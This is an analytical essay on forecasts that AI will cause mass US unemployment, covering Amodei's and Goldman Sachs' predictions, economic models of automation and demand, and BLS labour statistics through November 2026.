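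Citrini called its essay "a scenario, not a prediction", so it would be unfair to score its 10.2 percent figure as a forecast. But the essay also dates the steps leading to that figure. In the scenario, job openings have fallen below 5.5 million by October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people per opening, or roughly 9 million unemployed. The actual count in November was 6.9 million. The scenario's first year did not happen as described, though the events could still occur later.

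### What a 10 percent unemployment rate would take

Nobody can properly score the part of Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs, because he did not define them and the government doesn't count them. The part about unemployment is clear, and the early end of its time range has passed. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, thirteen months after the interview.

For unemployment to reach 10 percent by May 2030, the late end of the forecast, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million, to 17 million in a labour force of 170.5 million. That is an average of about 240,000 a month over the 42 months from November 2026.

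These are net figures. If 500,000 people a month lost their jobs to AI and 260,000 unemployed people found other work or stopped looking, the forecast would still be on track. One month's increase at this pace would be within the household survey's margin of error, but three or four in a row would be obvious.

Between December 2007 and October 2009, when unemployment reached 10.0 percent, the number of unemployed Americans rose by about 350,000 a month. Unemployment could reach Amodei's lower figure by rising more slowly than it did then, but the rise would have to last almost twice as long. If 2027 passes without any increase, as Goldman's outlook roughly implies, the required pace would rise to the same 350,000 a month, adding 10 million unemployed in the 29 months from December 2027. Reaching Amodei's upper figure of 20 percent would require an increase of about 650,000 a month starting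 now.

An unemployment rate of 10 percent by May 2030 is still arithmetically possible, but a severe recession could also raise it that high with little contribution from AI. Reaching 10 percent would match the number in Amodei's forecast without showing that he was right about the cause.

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since. In an essay in January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create an underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. In May he said on stage that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). That would keep everyone employed only if customers wanted about ten times as much of what the workers produce. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies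 and that this could cause "big disruption".

In June Amodei was gloomier again, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these statements with McCrory's view that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market. It is unclear how firmly Amodei still stands by the numbers he gave in 2025. Lichtenberg thinks he may have changed his mind in May because of new evidence, or may have seen a disadvantage in frightening people while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon.

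### How Goldman Sachs reaches 9 percent

Joseph Briggs, who co-leads Goldman's global economics team, assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. He then estimates from history how many people lose their jobs when technology makes an economy more productive. Zhao Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the ratios in his October 2026 note. For each 1 percent that technology added to productivity, 0.5 to 0.6 percent of workers lost or left their jobs, and hiring fell by about 0.2 percent of employment. Multiplying gives the two headline figures:

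- displaced workers: 15 × 0.6 = 9 percent
- slower hiring: 15 × 0.2 = 3 percent

In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had estimated displacement at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, notes that they used the same 15 percent productivity figure then. So the increase to 9 percent seems to come from a new reading of how earlier technologies affected jobs, not from AI's progress since.

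On Goldman Sachs' podcast in June 2026, Briggs said that about 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people, would be "reallocated to new positions" over ten years. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reported this as a permanent loss, although Briggs had said he expected more than enough new jobs to absorb the displaced workers in the long run. He pointed out that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs in a normal year and destroys about 29 million. Replacing 15 million jobs over a decade would mean creating an extra 1.5 million a year, an increase of only about 5 percent.

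Whether they could do so in time depends on the speed of the change. Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any single year. Zhao reports that, in Goldman's historical data, each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and that the effect faded after about two years. A 15 percent gain spread over ten years would be 1.5 percent a year, with an annual push on unemployment of 0.45 to 0.6 points. If the entire gain came at once, the same ratio would add 4.5 to 6 points, raising unemployment from 4.0 percent to between 8.5 and 10 percent. This is a rough extrapolation, since no past technology raised productivity by 15 percent overnight, but it suggests that much of the gap between Goldman's and Amodei's forecasts depends on how fast employers adopt AI and whether new jobs appear as they did before.

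Current effects are far smaller than they would have to be for either forecast to come true. Briggs estimated in June that AI was slowing US job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month. Displacing 15 million people over ten years would average 125,000 a month, about ten times as many. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the lower one is a net effect on job growth and many displaced workers would quickly find other jobs. In early December, Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quoted Dong as writing that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months", mainly in industries such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

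History may also not give the right ratio. Goldman's note looked at 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, such as photo processors, file clerks and travel agents. On average they lost 25 percent of their jobs in five years, and photo processors lost nearly 60 percent. In 17 of the 25, the decline came more from people leaving or losing their jobs than from slower hiring. So far the pattern with AI seems to be the opposite, with weak hiring and few layoffs. Either the layoffs are still to come, as Goldman believes, or AI is affecting jobs differently from the technologies behind Briggs's estimate.

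### Exposure figures and job switches

In March 2026, Goldman repeated its figure of 300 million jobs. The figure counts jobs exposed to automation, so it is not a forecast of unemployment, and it has no deadline. In the same article, Goldman said AI could automate tasks that take up 25 percent of US working hours, but it expected only 6 to 7 percent of workers to be displaced.

Readers often miss this difference because headlines drop it. *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports McKinsey's November 2025 estimate that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours. McKinsey wrote that adoption "may take decades". The trade site Workplace Insight ran the story under the headline *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent of US jobs*, but its article says that AI and robots could do about 40 percent of jobs if organisations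 chose to redesign how they work. Someone who read only that headline would expect mass job loss, while Lichtenberg's headline gives the opposite impression of the same McKinsey research.

McKinsey's forecasts are about people changing occupation. Confino (2023), in *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says*, reports that the firm forecast 12 million switches by 2030 and did not expect mass unemployment. In September 2026, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimated that about 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations may need to switch to another over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. The number has hardly changed since 2023, but the end date is five years later, so the forecast is now for slower change.

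Ramírez and colleagues think the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces, but they worry that workers will struggle to move from the shrinking jobs to the growing ones. Only about one in seven of those who need to switch could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid 40 percent of jobs, chiefly office support, retail and transport. Amodei, by contrast, was talking about young people starting careers in law, finance and consulting.

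This forecast will be hard to score even in 2035, because McKinsey included other long-term trends besides AI and no survey records whether people who changed occupation needed to. Statisticians could check whether the shrinking occupations shrank by about as much as McKinsey expected, but that would not show how much of the decline AI caused.

### What economists and professional forecasters expect

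The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports numerical forecasts from a much larger group. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

The researchers described different speeds of AI progress and asked how likely each was by 2030. In their moderate scenario, AI can manage complex business roles and finish programming tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid one, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial work. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent.

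Despite this, economists expected labour force participation and economic growth in 2030 to stay close to their existing trends. Some argued that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and others argued that shortages of power and chips would hold AI back. The economists were more pessimistic about the long run, with a median forecast of 58 percent participation in 2050, compared with the 62.2 percent the Congressional Budget Office projects.

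The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more useful for judging Amodei, because they show what economists would expect if he were right about the technology. The median economist expected participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the decline. The corresponding forecast for unemployment was only 6 percent. Each percentage point of participation is about 2.76 million people, so the drop by 2030 would take almost 10 million people out of the labour force, about as many as Amodei's lower figure would add to the unemployed. Even if AI became very capable, then, most economists would not expect 10 percent unemployment, but they would expect millions of people to leave the labour force, almost none of whom would be counted in the unemployment rate.

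These answers are uncertain. For participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' 80 percent ranges ran from 45.5 to 61 percent.

Acemoglu told Goldman in June 2026 that he expected some net job losses within five years, but "less than two to four percent". US employment is about 164 million, so 4 percent would be 6.5 million jobs. If all of those workers kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would reach just under 8 percent. Acemoglu doubted that AI would spread quickly because large employers still lacked reliable, ready-made products to adopt. He expected larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers and neglect AI that helps them. He also said that breakthroughs in robotics would expose far more jobs to automation, since physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

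### Faster progress than forecast, and fewer job losses

Job losses have been small, but the forecasts of them are harder to dismiss than they would be if AI had disappointed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
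|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
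| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By Todd's account, it did so in September 2026.

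Some of the forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a set of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close. For instance, forecasters expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7 percent. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than they expected. The larger errors came in 2026.

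Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment, even though they expected much weaker AI. This counts against the assumption that employment falls in step with what AI can do. It is less reassuring about the future, because the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey finished answering in February 2026, before much of the year's progress in AI. They might now give the rapid scenario a probability above 14 percent and forecast a larger fall in participation.

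Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18. If Amodei's five-year forecast took three times as long, the upper end of that range, its deadline would move from 2030 to 2040. But the leaders Todd scored were mostly predicting what their own systems would be able to do, and unemployment also depends on decisions by millions of employers.

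## How automating tasks does or does not become unemployment

An AI system that can do a clerk's tasks affects the unemployment rate only through decisions by employers, customers and clerks. The table lists the steps from automation to unemployment in order, with what can interrupt each one.

| Step | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|
| AI does the task well enough to use | Errors, and the time people spend finding them |
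| Employers adopt it | Cost, regulation, managers who want to keep their staff |
| Each job takes fewer hours | The remaining tasks expand to fill the day |
| The occupation needs fewer people | Lower prices bring in more customers |
| The economy needs fewer people | New tasks appear, and customers spend their savings on other things |
| People lose jobs or fail to get them | Workers retire or move on anyway |
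| The household survey counts them as unemployed | They take other work or stop looking |

### Reliability and adoption

Suppose a person needs an hour to write a report. AI drafts it in seconds, but the person must spend 15 minutes checking the draft and write the report from scratch if the draft is bad. If one draft in five is bad, the average report takes 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, which saves more than half the time. If three in four are bad, it takes 60 minutes and AI saves no time. Mistakes also become more likely as jobs get longer. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

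*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models full automation as a threshold. If AI alone reaches the accuracy a task requires, the firm can automate the task fully. If it falls short, people have to make up the difference, and AI saves only part of their time. A small improvement could therefore let AI replace workers on a task it had only helped them with. AI has mostly helped workers so far, but that is weak evidence that it will continue to.

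Employers also have to adopt the system and then cut staff. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators. Lichtenberg cites the political writer Richard Hanania's list of reasons a manager might keep employees whose reports AI can write, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong. These reasons are plausible guesses, not findings. Such reluctance would probably delay job losses more than prevent them, because a company with idle staff has higher costs than a rival without them.

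### Tasks that AI cannot do

Exposure scores treat a job's tasks as if they were separate, but in many jobs one badly done task spoils the rest. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied the idea to AI. In their model, a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together:

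output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a worker splits a 40-hour week evenly among five tasks. Each task has a quality of 1, and output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks but does them only half as well, which leaves the worker 13 hours and 20 minutes for each of the other three. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, so the quality of each of those three tasks rises to 1.67. Output becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.67³, or about 1.16, an increase of 16 percent despite AI's worse work on its two tasks.

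Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another like this. The tasks that AI cannot do are bottlenecks that keep a person in the job, and that person's work becomes more valuable. But this result depends on the assumption that extra time improves the work. A lawyer may give better advice after spending twice as long with a client, but a payroll clerk cannot improve a payslip that is already correct. Where extra time adds nothing, a firm gains more by employing fewer people.

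Jobs with few tasks offer less protection against unemployment. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm would save the worker's whole wage if that were the last task left to automate, but would still need the worker if 19 others remained. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have much higher exposure scores but at least seven or eight different tasks. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living. Self-driving trucks already carry freight commercially, though only on limited routes.

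This reasoning also implies that job losses could be sudden. Automating one task after another makes the worker more productive, until so few tasks remain that automating them would eliminate the job. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. Stable employment in an exposed occupation could mean that the job is safe or that firms are waiting until they can automate nearly all of it.

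The order of tasks also affects how often a person has to check AI's work. If AI can do four consecutive steps, a person can hand them all over and check the result once, but has to hand over and check four times if other steps come between them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

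Employers can also redesign the job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have one person both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or split the two tasks between specialists. The effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining problems are harder and fewer people can handle them, so wages may rise while employment falls. If it does the hardest part instead, more people qualify for the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall.

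Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for this kind of redesign in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and judge which ones generative AI could speed up. The average exposure of advertised work to generative AI declined during 2023 and then partly recovered. Of the decline they measured from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52 percent came from firms advertising fewer of the more exposed kinds of job. Another 39.5 percent came from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of job, which a study that only counts the jobs in each occupation would miss. Advertisements show what employers ask for rather than what employees do, and firms may have changed them for reasons other than AI.

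Economists apply the same idea of bottlenecks, which they call weak links, to the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that desktop computers give people 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

### Whether customers buy more

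If each worker produces more, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the relationship from two assumptions: labour is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass on savings. If output per worker rises by a factor A, the price then falls to 1/A of what it was. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If e stays constant, sales grow by a factor of Aᵉ, while each unit needs only 1/A as much labour. So

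employment after ÷ employment before = Aᵉ ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill 40 percent of a job. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 20 = 80, so A is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. If e is 0.5, employment falls by about 11 percent (1.25^(−0.5) ≈ 0.89). If e is 1.5, it rises by about 12 percent (1.25^0.5 ≈ 1.12). The table also shows the case Amodei described in May 2026, in which AI automates 90 percent of a job and A is 10.

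| Elasticity e | Employment if A = 1.25 | Employment if A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales do not change) | −20% | −90% |
| 0.5 | −11% | −68% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +12% | +216% |

A more powerful technology therefore doesn't necessarily destroy more jobs. It magnifies whatever effect the demand response produces, in either direction.

Bessen tested the idea on two centuries of American manufacturing. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and the mills hired more workers. As prices fell, people who could afford only one set of clothes bought a second, and later they bought curtains. Once they had about as much cloth as they wanted, further price cuts barely raised sales. Bessen's rough estimates of e show the same change in steel and cars.

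| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Once the elasticity of demand, e, had dropped below 1, productivity growth reduced employment. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused part of that fall, especially after 1995.

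Nobody knows whether demand for the office services that AI makes cheaper is elastic, as demand for cloth was in 1810, or inelastic, as it was in 1995. Bessen mentions that the number of paralegals rose as software took over the search through legal documents, which suggests an elasticity above 1 for that work. The formula also overstates the fall in price when wages are only part of a firm's costs. If they are half, the 20 percent saving in labour in the example lowers the price by only 10 percent. With e at 1.5, employment then falls by about 6 percent instead of rising by 12, and e would have to exceed about 2.1 for the firm to hire more people.

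Bessen limited the argument to the following ten or twenty years, because later on AI might saturate markets or replace people completely. If AI replaces people completely, higher sales no longer require more workers. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But Bessen wrote the chapter before ChatGPT and assumed that AI would keep failing at many of the things people do at work, which is much less safe to assume now.

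### Spending elsewhere and new tasks

Jobs lost in one industry can reappear in others, because customers who spend less on one product have more money for the rest. When e is 0.5 in the example above, the price falls by 20 percent and sales rise by about 12 percent, so customers spend about 11 percent less on the product, which matches the fall in employment. Spending the difference on restaurant meals and home repairs creates jobs there, but spending it on things that machines make almost unaided creates very few. If the firm doesn't cut its price at all, the savings go to its owners, who may spend a smaller share of them.

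In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces it because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The reinstatement effect increases it because new tasks appear that people do better than machines. For instance, a bank that automates bookkeeping displaces clerks, but it reinstates labour if it then hires people to investigate the suspicious payments that its software finds.

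Automation also helps the remaining workers by making firms more productive, but this effect can be tiny. An employer may replace an employee with AI that does the same task for 95 percent of what the employee costs. That saves only 5 percent, so the price hardly changes and customers buy little more. Mediocre AI that is just good enough to replace workers could therefore be worse for them than excellent AI that makes the product much cheaper.

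Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their article to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement of workers in new tasks, and slower productivity growth. They inferred this from industry data and did not count new tasks. The balance between displacement and reinstatement had therefore shifted against workers before generative AI, yet unemployment was only 3.7 percent in 2019. New work does not have to keep pace with automation every year to prevent mass unemployment, though workers may do worse in other ways. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, expects that workers will have to make disruptive moves to new industries even without mass unemployment.

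### How an occupation can shrink without layoffs

Suppose 100,000 people work as claims clerks, and a tenth of them leave the occupation every year to retire, take a promotion or change career. If employers replace only half of the leavers, the occupation shrinks by 5 percent a year, or 14 percent in three years, without anyone losing a job. The decline instead affects people who would have become clerks. Some find other work, some stay at university, and only those who keep looking for work without finding any count as unemployed.

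Even if this happened in many occupations at once, the unemployment rate might barely change. The most exposed tenth of the workforce is about 16.4 million people. If their occupations all shrank by 5 percent in a year because employers left vacancies unfilled, there would be 820,000 fewer jobs. If a quarter of the people who would have filled those jobs were still looking for work at the end of the year, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.12 percentage points higher, which is less than the sampling error of the household survey.

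US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, according to Lichtenberg. Total employment changes little in a month, so around 5.4 million people must have left their jobs, about 3.8 million of them for reasons other than a layoff, such as quitting or retiring. Many of those who left moved to another employer in the same occupation, so occupations cannot shrink as fast as people leave jobs.

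Employers can avoid layoffs only if jobs disappear no faster than workers leave. If the 11 percent fall in the earlier example took five years, the occupation would shrink by a little over 2 percent a year. If a tenth of its workers left each year, employers could easily manage that by not replacing some of them. If the 68 percent fall in the table also took five years, the occupation would shrink by about 21 percent a year, twice the rate of departures, and employers would have to lay people off.

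A general slowdown in hiring can raise unemployment even without any extra layoffs. Leaving aside people who enter or leave the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at

s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. If s is 1.2 percent and f is 28.8 percent, the rate is 4 percent. If f falls by a tenth because firms hire less, the rate rises to 4.4 percent. But if s also falls by a tenth, because firms lay off fewer people, it goes back to 4 percent. This is how an economy in which employers hire little and fire little can have a normal unemployment rate while graduates and others without a job wait longer to get one.

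The 25 occupations in Goldman Sachs' October 2026 note don't fit this gentle account very well. Zhao reports that the yearly rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. The first rate combines resignations with dismissals, so it doesn't show how many people employers forced out.

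### The recession hypothesis

Employers may wait for a recession to cut jobs that technology has made unnecessary. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued this in 2012 about routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, which follow set procedures. They found that nearly all losses of these jobs since the mid-1980s came in downturns, and that the jobs did not return in the recoveries.

Goldman's more recent data show a similar pattern. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs stayed roughly level during expansions and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. One explanation is that firms lose less by reorganising when business is slow. An insurer that replaces its claims department risks losing customers, but when few new claims are coming in it has less to lose and more need to save money.

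Across the 25 occupations, each additional percentage point of national unemployment was associated with an extra 4 percent fall in employment over five years. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by five points, as the one that began in December 2007 did, would cut employment in such occupations by 20 percent, on top of the 25 percent they lost on average. Those job losses would deepen the recession, which is why Joseph Briggs of Goldman thinks AI could amplify the business cycle.

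Recessions also make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people who lost a job to technology during a recession were out of work about three weeks longer, relative to other displaced workers, than people who lost one to technology at other times. They were also more likely to become unemployed again or to leave the labour force. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, puts the current delay in finding work at about five weeks for workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs, and reports that those aged 35 and over are affected most.

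The hypothesis would explain why there have been few AI layoffs in a growing economy, but a simpler explanation is that AI has replaced few people. The historical evidence is only a handful of recessions, and each had other causes of job loss. For example, China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the pandemic closed workplaces in 2020. A new recession would be a better test, and the hypothesis would gain support if exposed occupations failed to recover afterwards while others did.

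### When theory predicts mass unemployment

Mass unemployment is possible in economic theory, but it requires several unfavourable conditions at the same time:

1. AI spreads faster than workers retire, retrain or move.
2. It shrinks many occupations at once, so displaced workers cannot simply switch to a similar job.
3. Demand responds weakly, both for the cheaper products and for everything else.
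4. AI can also do most of the new work that appears.

The first three could cause years of high unemployment, but people would eventually move into new work. The fourth could make high unemployment permanent. Faster, Please!'s *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse* quotes Goldman's economists, who doubt that a rise in unemployment would be permanent as long as people keep an advantage in some parts of production.

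Even if AI could do everything, employment would still depend on wages. If a computer can do an hour of somebody's work for $2, no employer will pay much more than $2 for a person to do it. Minimum wage laws would forbid many such jobs, and few people with savings, a pension or a working spouse would accept the rest. Leontief compared workers to horses, which lost their work once they produced less than they cost to keep. Many people would stop looking for work, so the labour force participation rate could fall much further than the unemployment rate rose.

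Amodei has come close to arguing that all of these conditions will hold. He describes AI as a fast-moving general substitute for labour, which would affect many occupations at once and do the new jobs too. However, his remark about the remaining 10 percent of the job suggests that the condition on demand may not hold. In Citrini Research's scenario, demand is weak because laid-off office workers spend less. But the money that companies in the scenario save on wages and spend on AI becomes income for chip makers, builders and shareholders, so total demand falls only if these recipients spend less of it than the office workers did.

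Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the two groups' disagreement to weak links, the tasks that still need people. Many economists think these tasks will hold back the whole economy for decades, while people in AI companies expect AI to take them over fairly soon. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), criticises the paper's treatment of weak links and expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, because automation will come sooner. These are forecasts of growth rather than unemployment, but the tasks that limit growth are also the ones for which employers still need people.

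Physical work, about half of the total by Acemoglu's estimate, is the most obvious remaining weak link. Language models alone cannot fit a boiler or lift a patient. An office worker replaced by AI could in principle retrain as an electrician, perhaps after a long apprenticeship and for lower pay. As long as that is possible, permanent mass unemployment depends more on progress in robotics than in language models.

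## What official US statistics show from 2022 to November 2026

US unemployment rose for about three years after ChatGPT came out, then fell during a year of very rapid progress in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI drives the national rate. But unemployment can also fall for bad reasons, such as people giving up on finding work, so the other official series matter too.

| | Nov 2022 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 |
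|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Rate for graduates aged 25 and over | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Rate for people aged 25 and over with only a high school diploma | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Unemployed people | 6.0 million | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |

The first column gives the figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published at the time, which later seasonal revisions may have changed slightly.

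Over the four years, the unemployment rate for graduates rose by 0.4 percentage points, while the rate for people with only a high school diploma fell by 0.1. One would expect this if AI were taking office work, but the rates for groups like these vary a lot from month to month. The rate for people without a high school diploma, for example, was 4.3 percent in September 2026, 5.8 in October and 5.0 in November. The graduate category also leaves out everyone under 25, the age group of most concern in the forecasts. Unemployment among teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, rose much more, from 11.3 to 13.5 percent.

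Employers added an average of 392,000 jobs a month in the first eleven months of 2022. In all of 2025 they added 181,000, according to PBS News' *130,000 jobs added in January while labor revisions cut hundreds of thousands* (2026). Growth then picked up to an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026, 30,000 of them in health care. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000.

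Manufacturing has gained 117,000 jobs since December 2025. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the gain partly to investment in AI. Financial activities, a sector with many office jobs, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025.

### Few layoffs and slow hiring

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers about hires and departures. In October 2026, employers hired 5.4 million people and 5.2 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). In September, employers laid off 1.6 million people. The bureau's first estimates for November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, were about 6.1 million hires and 1.4 million layoffs. Hiring has therefore fallen by roughly a tenth since then, even though employment is higher, and layoffs have risen slightly. Layoffs were 1 percent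 of employment in October, which Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes as close to a historic low.

Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are the quickest official sign of layoffs, but they are a poor measure of a slowdown in hiring. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits, even if the household survey counts them as unemployed.

The household survey also makes it possible to estimate how quickly people leave unemployment. In October 2022 there were 6.06 million unemployed people. In November there were 6.01 million, of whom 2.24 million had been jobless for less than five weeks. The other 3.77 million must have been unemployed in October too, so about 38 percent of October's unemployed had left unemployment within a month. For November 2026 the same calculation gives about 30 percent:

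1 − (6.87 − 1.9) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 0.30

Some of those who left unemployment had stopped looking rather than found a job, and one month's figures are noisy, but the drop is large. The number of newly unemployed people also fell, from 2.2 million to 1.9 million. The two changes largely cancel out, so the unemployment rate is only 0.3 points higher than in 2022. People who lose a job, or are looking for a first one, take much longer to find work. Those out of work for 27 weeks or more made up 20.6 percent of the unemployed in November 2022 and 28.0 percent in November 2026.

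Employers would produce this pattern if they used AI instead of filling vacancies, or if they were cautious for any other reason. The national totals don't show how much each contributes. The latest figures on job openings are some evidence against the AI explanation. Openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, and Irwin points out that they rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which are among the industries that seem most vulnerable to AI. But advertised jobs aren't always filled, and employment in financial activities still fell by about 5,000 in November.

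### How much unemployment could be hidden

The published labour force shrank from 171.5 million in November 2025 to 170.5 million in November 2026. If the missing million had simply given up looking, the fall in unemployment would be an illusion. One way to estimate how much it could hide is to suppose that participation had stayed at its November 2025 level while employment was the same as it actually was:

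1. Participation in November 2025 was 171.5 ÷ 274.6, or 62.5 percent.
2. Applied to the November 2026 population of 275.8 million, that gives a labour force of 172.3 million.
3. There were 163.6 million people in work, so 8.6 million would have been unemployed.
4. The unemployment rate would have been 8.6 ÷ 172.3, or 5.0 percent.

The 5.0 percent estimate is too high, mostly for a technical reason. If it were right, unemployment would have risen by half a percentage point over the year instead of falling by the same amount.

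For its household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews a sample of people and scales up their answers using Census Bureau estimates of how many people of each age, sex and ethnicity live in the country. It switches to new estimates every January without revising earlier months. The January 2026 estimates included fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom don't. *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) applied the new estimates to December 2025, which lowered the labour force by 1.4 million and the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points but left the unemployment rate unchanged.

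The switch therefore removed more people from the labour force than the whole published decline of about 1 million. Without it, the labour force would have grown by almost 400,000 over the year. Applying the same correction to November 2025 lowers participation in that month from 62.5 to 62.0 percent, and the example then gives:

- labour force: 62.0 percent of 275.8 million = 171.0 million
- unemployed: 171.0 − 163.6 = 7.4 million
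- unemployment rate: 7.4 ÷ 171.0 = 4.3 percent

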